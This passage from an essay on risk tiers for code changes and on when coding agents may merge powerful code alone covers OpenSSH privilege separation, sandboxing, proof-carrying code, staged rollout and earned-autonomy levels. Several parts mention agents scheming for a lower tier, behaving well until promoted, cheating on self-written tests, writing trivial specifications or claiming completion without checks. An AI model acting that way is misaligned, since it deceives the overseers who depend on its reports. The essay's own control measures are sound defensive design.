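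Critics of authority ratings can point out that serious outages often begin in settings, data or automation that looked routine. *A Preliminary Study on Explaining Risk of Code Changes* (2026) lists misconfiguration and subtle interactions as causes of severe incidents at a large, unnamed technology company. Meta says that code causes the largest share of its severe incidents and that configuration changes cause another large share.

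This is a good argument against rating files by how they look, but a weaker one against rating them by what they control. The time limit on the test stand's shutdown would get a high tier under the second method, even though it is a single number. However, a team can rate only the changes it sees, and many companies edit settings and data outside pull requests. Those edits need to be rated too.

Amazon's wiki is harder to rate by authority because the page held no permissions, yet its outdated text apparently affected a live shop through an agent and an engineer. A more practical approach is to rate any change based on such a document by what the change controls, and to require evidence for it from another source. Rating every internal document by the decisions it might influence would be unworkable.

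### Small harms that add up

Many low-tier changes can together cause serious harm. In the online shop, a page-style change has an expected loss of $4. If agents make 200 of these changes a week, the expected loss is $41,600 a year, slightly more than the $40,000 expected from one change to the access-role file.

Tran and colleagues link AI-generated C++ code to a 5–8% increase in the use of computing resources, partly because it copies data unnecessarily. Few reviewers would put an extra copy in a high tier, but the cost is considerable across a large company's servers. Giving the model feedback on known problems reduced the targeted warnings by 11.1%.

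A company should limit and monitor the total of these changes rather than put them all in a higher tier, because a reviewer's time would cost more than the $4 at stake. Meta caps each RACER task at between 10 and 2,000 merged changes a day and can pause a task that causes incidents. Caps like these also limit the damage when an agent repeats one mistake across many changes.

### A top tier that keeps growing

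An authority rating stops being useful if nearly everything gets the top tier. Meta had a similar problem before it used the risk score. Experts listed sensitive folders, and the company blocked changes to them during code freezes. According to Abreu and colleagues, the lists needed constant manual updates and blocked harmless edits, such as new comments.

Rating by authority doesn't limit the share of changes that can land in a high tier. If 80% of a payment company's changes can move money, then 80% belong in a high tier. A learned score avoids this because the company chooses what share of changes to flag, such as the riskiest 10%.

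That rating would be correct, but it wouldn't help reviewers decide where to start. A learned score can rank changes within the tier, as long as a good score can't move a change out of it. The company should also track the tier's share of all changes, since growth may mean that shared code needs to be separated from the payment system.

### A decisive study

Meta comes closest to testing a rating properly, since it scores each change before the merge and records incidents afterwards. But its published results don't compare authority with the other predictors or measure the size of each loss. A more decisive study would work like this:

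1. Before each merge, software records the authority tier, size, author, sandbox settings and learned score, and nobody can edit the record later.
2. The company keeps its existing reviews and doesn't act on the new tiers. Otherwise, extra checks on high-tier changes would prevent failures and make the ratings look wrong.
3. For at least a year, researchers record incidents, reverts, vulnerabilities and their costs.
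4. Security experts inspect a random sample from every tier for flaws that nobody has noticed.
5. Researchers let each predictor flag the same share of changes and compare how much of the total loss each one catches.

Meta's score is a demanding benchmark for the last step. An authority tier containing 10% of changes should include more than 42.3% of severe incidents or, more importantly, a larger share of the total loss.

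The researchers would need to fix their definitions in advance. About 5% of changes cause incidents at Prime Video, compared with 0.17% in Meta's test, probably because the companies count different things. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* also shows that the results of earlier studies are hard to compare because they measured different units, including lines, files and whole pull requests.

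Few companies could run such a study alone. At Meta's incident rate, the online shop's 200 changes a week would produce about 18 severe incidents a year, and one expensive failure could determine the study's result. Several companies would have to pool their records, or a company that makes hundreds of thousands of changes a year would have to publish its own.

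## Conditions under which agents can work alone on powerful code

A team can let agents do more high-tier work alone by giving the code less authority, by proving that the code obeys the rule that matters, or by keeping any harm small and easy to undo. In the expected-loss formula, a proof lowers the chance of a flaw, while the other two methods lower the loss if a flaw occurs.

### Privilege separation in OpenSSH

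A server for remote logins has to read whatever strangers send it, and it also needs nearly unlimited power over the machine. OpenSSH originally did both jobs in one process, so a mistake almost anywhere in the code could give a stranger full control. Provos, Friedl and Honeyman (2003), in *Preventing Privilege Escalation*, describe how they split it. A small process called the monitor keeps the private key and the special privileges, and another process handles the network. A login now works like this:

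1. The monitor starts the second process, which gives up its privileges and can see only an empty folder.
2. That process reads everything the visitor sends.
3. When it needs something it can't do itself, such as checking a password, it sends the monitor a request from a short list.
4. The monitor carries out the request if the list allows it at this stage of the login, and shuts down if not.
5. After a successful login, the monitor starts a new process with that user's privileges and no others.

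The unprivileged process never receives the private key. It can only request a signature made with the key, and only once before login. An attacker who takes over the process can therefore make a few narrow requests but doesn't gain control of the machine.

After the split, 68% of the code, including libraries, ran without special privileges. Provos and colleagues changed about 950 of 44,000 existing lines and added about 3,000, and logins did not take measurably longer. They estimate that two-thirds of future mistakes would no longer give an attacker extra power, but this assumes that mistakes are spread evenly through the code. Their review of past flaws is better evidence. The split would have contained all five that they discuss, including one in a compression library that no audit of OpenSSH's own code could have found.

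The privileged third of the code is as dangerous as before. In July 2024, OpenSSH's developers fixed regreSSHion, a flaw in that code that could give strangers full control of some Linux servers. The release with the fix, OpenSSH 9.8, also split the server into smaller programs and removed the last way to turn off privilege separation. Miller (2024), in *Splitting of sshd binaries in 9.8?*, planned further splits, and OpenSSH 10.0 moved the code that handles login attempts into its own program. The developers are still finding code that can run with less privilege, more than 20 years after the first split.

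### A refund page in a lower tier

The online shop could do the same with refunds. Suppose its support page holds the payment key, so every change to the page belongs in the high tier. The team moves the key into a small refund service whose only operation is refunding a given order. The service checks that the customer paid and that total refunds for the order don't exceed its price. It also stops after refunding $1,000 in a day.

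A flaw in the support page can now cost at most $1,000 a day, or $7,000 if the finance team takes a week to notice. With the earlier assumptions (a 2% chance of a flaw and a 50% chance that something triggers it), the expected loss falls from $4,000 to $70, which is within the company's $100 limit. The company could tolerate a serious flaw in one in 35 changes instead of one in 2,000. The support page can therefore leave the high tier, as long as it has no other dangerous powers. The refund service stays in the high tier, but it is short and should rarely change, so a person can read every edit.

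The page still decides whether a customer deserves a refund, and the service can't check that decision. This is acceptable when a wrong decision costs $50, but sometimes the dangerous decision makes up almost all of the code. A team could put the password-reset handler's token checks in a separate service, but that service would contain most of the original 40 lines. An agent could then work alone on little more than the wording of the email.

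### Confining code while it runs

A company can confine the finished program as well as the agent that wrote it. *Why, and how you need to sandbox AI-Generated Code?* (Agrawal, 2026) demonstrates this with Cloudflare's Dynamic Workers. A host program loads AI-written code into an isolate, a compartment with its own memory that starts in about a millisecond. The host then passes in the few operations the code needs, such as a database query that covers only one user's records, and one setting cuts off the code's network access.

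If the code has to contact an outside service, the host can route the request through a checkpoint that accepts only listed addresses and adds the credentials itself, so the code never receives a key it could leak. The code can perform only the operations on its list, so the team doesn't have to predict every dangerous operation.

Isolates run only a few programming languages, have no file system and keep no data between runs. A program that needs more has to run in a container, a full Linux environment that takes seconds to start and gives the code access to much more. Agrawal works for Cloudflare, which sells both isolates and containers, but the tradeoff is a familiar one.

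AI Engineer (2026) points out that the host chooses whether to block a Dynamic Worker's network access. The file that contains this setting therefore belongs in the high tier. Confinement also can't stop a program that is allowed to issue refunds from issuing the wrong ones.

### Proof-carrying code

When code can't do its job with less authority, a team can demand a proof. George Necula and Peter Lee described the basic method, proof-carrying code, in 1996:

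1. The receiver publishes a rule that all code must obey, such as never reading memory outside a certain area.
2. The author writes the code and a formal proof that it obeys the rule.
3. The receiver's software works out from the code itself what the proof has to establish, then checks every step.
4. The receiver runs the code only if the whole proof is valid.

A computer can check a proof mechanically, even though finding one can be very hard. Necula and Lee tried the method on small programs that filter network traffic inside an operating system. Checking each proof took one to three milliseconds, and the filters then needed no safety checks while they ran.

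The receiver doesn't have to trust the author, because an agent that wants a lower tier can write a misleading description but can't get a false proof past a sound checker. A proof is therefore unusually good evidence when the agent may be scheming, since a clean record on past tasks might be part of the scheme. The receiver still has to trust the checker, the tools that turn the code into a running program, and above all the rule.

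### How often agents can prove their code correct

In *A Benchmark for Vericoding* (2025), Bursuc and colleagues asked language models to write code for thousands of formal specifications and prove that the code met them. The models succeeded on 82% of tasks in Dafny, a language built for verification, 44% in Verus, which verifies Rust code, and 27% in Lean. Each language had a different set of tasks, so the rates don't rank the languages fairly.

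*VERINA* (2025) also tested whether models could write the specification. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote a sound and complete specification for about half of the tasks, but a valid proof for fewer than one in 20. The models it tested are old and proof-writing has improved quickly, so current success rates are probably much higher.

If an agent's proof fails, the checker rejects it, and the agent can try again or send the change to a person. A 27% success rate therefore adds retries and human work, but it doesn't mean the other 73% of attempts reach customers. Scale is a more serious limit, because most benchmark tasks involve one short function with a clear purpose, while a login system has many parts that affect one another.

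### Cedar and the limits of a specification

Amazon Web Services (AWS) uses proofs to check Cedar, a language for writing access rules. An application sends Cedar a request, such as "may Alice read invoice 7?", and Cedar applies the company's rules. AWS wrote a model of Cedar in Lean and proved, for example, that a rule forbidding access always overrides one allowing it. The proofs cover only the model, and customers run a separate program written in Rust. AWS therefore still has to test the program against the model, using millions of random inputs. *How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen et al., 2024) reports that the proofs exposed four bugs and testing found another 21.

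Nor can the proofs make up for a bad rule. Here are two rules for the shop's invoices:

```
permit(principal, action == Action::"readInvoice", resource)
when { resource.owner == principal };

permit(principal, action, resource);
```

The first policy lets customers read only their own invoices. The second lets everybody do everything, and Cedar would enforce it perfectly. The application also has to check every request with Cedar, and any page that skips this check is unprotected.

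A specification can fail more subtly. Suppose an agent proves that a function never issues a refund larger than the order's price. The function could still refund a $50 order twice, since each refund is within the limit. The team needed to specify that the total refunded for an order never exceeds its price, even if the server restarts halfway through a refund.

Agents do worst where nobody has stated the policy, as their near-total failure on information exposure showed. A proof can't fix that until a person decides who may see what. If the agent writes the specification too, it can make the proof easy by specifying very little. A person should therefore approve the specification and store it where the agent can't edit it. The person may then need to read only a few lines instead of several hundred.

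### Staged release and rollback

A company can limit the harm a flaw causes instead of preventing the flaw. In a staged release, a small share of users get the new version first while software monitors errors. If the error rate rises, an automatic rollback restores the old version. ByteByteGo's *How Spotify Ships to 675 Million Users Every Week Without Breaking Things* describes an app release that goes to 1% of users on a Tuesday and to everyone on Wednesday if nothing alarming appears.

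Suppose a broken checkout would cost an online shop $100,000 a day. If only 1% of customers get the broken version and the shop rolls it back within an hour, the loss is about $42. Limiting a release in this way can reduce the potential loss enough for an agent to deploy a change alone, even if the change has high authority over sales.

The saving depends on the team noticing when the code fails. Singer reports in *AI Changed How Spotify Builds* that an automated library upgrade in 2026 passed Spotify's checks, then failed in production and affected users. Spotify responded by strengthening its safeguards, expanding its capacity to roll back changes and scheduling automated changes for when the team that owns the code is at work. Singer also warns that each release can look healthy while small regressions accumulate. Comparing a new version only with the previous one would miss this, so a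 team should also compare it with one from several months earlier.

Staged release offers much less protection when the code controls access, because limiting a new version to 1% of users doesn't limit the data it can reach. If a new password-reset handler has a flaw, one attacker in that first 1% may be able to take over any account on the site, and the error rate may never rise.

### Harm that a rollback can't undo

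Restoring the old code leaves several kinds of harm in place:

- Leaked data stays leaked, because nobody can recall the copies.
- A completed payment is gone unless the recipient or the bank returns it.
- Physical damage remains, whether to a machine or to the technician beside it.
- An intruder who got in through a flawed login check may have created other accounts, which still work afterwards.
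- Deleted records are lost unless the company has a backup that the faulty code couldn't reach.
- Software that customers have already installed stays on their machines, as it did after the Nx attack.

A delay can make some otherwise irreversible actions reversible. If a shop holds each refund for a day before sending it, the finance team can cancel a suspicious batch. A company can also mark records as deleted and erase them a month later. Leaked data can't be taken back, so for code that reads secrets, narrower access helps more than a faster rollback.

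### How companies grant autonomy now

The gaming platform Roblox lets some AI-written changes reach users without a person reading them. In *Prompt to Prod*, Swerdlow describes these as a "small subset" of production changes, mainly on the homepage and in experiments. Roblox started with experiments because it can limit each one to a small group of users. To prepare, engineers mostly had to add tests, staging deployments and automatic rollback, which aren't specific to AI and which the company arguably should have had already.

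Roblox's compliance staff at first refused to let an AI review replace a human one. To build confidence, the company measured how often engineers adopted reviewers' suggestions. They adopted 68–70% of the AI's suggestions and 55% of those from people. These rates show that engineers find the AI's comments useful, but not that the AI catches dangerous flaws. A reviewer that overlooks a missing access check makes no suggestion about it, so its acceptance rate doesn't fall.

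Roblox's way of recording unstated policies is more promising. Its software searched the reviews of about 700,000 pull requests for advice that reviewers often repeated. According to Roblox (2026), experts choose which pieces of advice become rules, and an agent then checks all changes against them. This can turn an experienced engineer's habits into rules an agent can follow, but it can't capture a policy that no reviewer ever mentioned.

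Spotify's *Coding Is No Longer the Constraint* (2026) says that the company has merged more than 2.5 million automated maintenance changes, most with no human involved. Nearly all of them must have come from conventional scripts, which make the same predictable edit in many places, rather than from Honk, Spotify's coding agent. InfoQ (2026) reported in March that Honk's merged changes had reached only about 1,000 every ten days, up from 1,000 in three months.

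The rules for Honk's work seem more cautious. An engineer in charge of a migration may approve its pull requests without a second reviewer, and in March Spotify was still only considering automatic merging for documentation. Spotify is under strong pressure to relax these rules because its engineers now open pull requests 76% more often and someone has to review them.

Roblox and Spotify say more about what they let through than what they exclude, while Vercel, Ona and Meta name sensitive areas where a person must review changes. StrongDM, which sells software for controlling access to company systems, is an exception. Willison (2026) describes a team there that allows no hand-written code, and notes that tests written by agents help only if the agents don't cheat. None of these accounts includes a rate of serious harm, and companies have little reason to publicise experiments that went badly.

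### Autonomy earned by class of task

These companies mostly use judgement to decide when to give agents more autonomy, one kind of work at a time. *Soei* (Khan and Kumar K S, 2026) proposed in October that agents should earn autonomy separately for each class of task and lose it automatically when their results get worse.

| Level | What the agent may do | Main evidence required |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Suggest code | None |
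| L1 | Edit files with a person's approval | A record of which edits succeeded and which work nobody checked |
| L2 | Finish work without approval at each step | A check behind every claim of completion, or a warning that there is none |
| L3 | Run several agents that build on each other's work | Exact origins for every file, and checks behind at least 95% of completion claims |
| L4 | Merge and deploy within set rules | Signed records for each release, results from independent tests, and automatic demotion |

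The pilot data suggest that agents are far from meeting these conditions. In 45 sessions by one developer using one product, 23.4% of the episodes in which an agent edited code ended without any check after the last edit (95% confidence interval 17.1% to 35.7%). Agents marked 322 to-do items complete after editing code, but only 42.2% of those had a check in between, and L3 would require 95%. The prototype records only that a check ran, not whether the code passed.

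Whether an agent can work alone on powerful code depends on how the company defines a class of task, which the proposal leaves open. If "website changes" is one class, an agent that has only recoloured buttons could earn the right to edit access roles alone. Each class should therefore contain tasks from only one tier.

An agent can earn autonomy much more easily after a team has reduced the code's authority. It would need about 6,000 flawless changes to show that it met the shop's original refund limit. Once the refund service holds the key, a little over 100 flawless changes to the support page would be enough. These figures assume 95% confidence, independent changes, and careful examination of each change.

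The shop should keep the $1,000 cap after promoting the agent, because a scheming agent could behave well until it is promoted. The shop should also collect new evidence whenever the underlying model changes. Khan and Kumar K S give a model upgrade as an example of what could trigger a demotion.

### Checking by a second model

A company that can't review every change may want another AI model to review them. LeadDev's *AI coding made us faster. Why did incidents increase?* (2026) warns that when a model writes both the code and the tests, it "tests its own assumptions".

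The Last Secure Code Benchmark gives some support for having a different model review the code. The best of its six agents produced secure, working code on 25.1% of tasks, while at least one of the six did so on 44.0%. A company would reach 44.0% only if it ran all six and could always pick out a secure, working version when there was one. The agents failed on partly different tasks, but they weren't asked to find flaws in each other's code, so the result doesn't show that one would catch another's mistakes.

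The failures also overlap more than the pooled figure might suggest. If the six agents had failed independently, at least one would have succeeded on about 76% of tasks, based on their individual success rates. On some tasks every model fails, probably because they all lack the same unstated policy. A reviewer that also lacks that policy has no reason to object.

Direct tests of AI reviewers are more encouraging but small. In a preliminary experiment on about 500 lines of code, Winninger (2026, *Steerability via constraints*) found that a small model caught 6 of 11 planted flaws. It caught 10 when strict coding rules and a documentation tool made the code easier to review.

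Even a good reviewer leaves too much risk in the highest tiers. In the copying experiment, agents identified about 70% of the vulnerabilities they had reproduced. If a reviewer caught that share of the shop's flaws, a 2% flaw rate would fall to 0.6%, or about one in 170. The reviewer would have to catch 97.5% of flaws to meet the original refund limit and 99.75% to meet the limit for the access-role file. A second model is a useful extra check, especially since it can raise a tier at little cost, but its approval alone can't justify letting an agent merge a change to access roles.

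### Matching autonomy to the code

The table applies these conditions to the main kinds of code. Each row assumes that the agent can't edit the safeguards it relies on.

| Kind of code | Condition | Autonomy the evidence supports |
|---|---|---|
| Wording and page styles | Facts the author can't set confirm the low tier, and the company caps the number of changes | Merge and deploy alone |
| Experiments on a few users | The code can't reach secrets or other customers' data, and rollback is automatic | Merge and deploy alone |
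| Routine library upgrades in ordinary services | Tests pass, a comparison shows no new capabilities, and the release is staged | Merge alone during working hours |
| Code that requests operations from a privileged service | The service caps the loss, and the agent has a clean record on this class of task | Merge alone while people inspect a sample |
| Small functions that hold keys or move money | A person approves a specification that covers the harm, and a checker accepts the proof | Change the code alone, but not the specification |
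| The same functions without a proof | Tests cover restarts, repeated requests and simultaneous requests | Propose changes for a person to approve |
| Logins, password resets and access roles | People write down who may do what, and testers try to break those rules | Propose changes for a person to approve |
| Pipelines, agent settings and rating tools | A program recognises the edit as one on a short list of safe ones | Merge listed edits alone and propose the rest |
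| Controllers for machinery | Independent safeguards exist that the agent didn't write | Propose changes for engineers to analyse and test |
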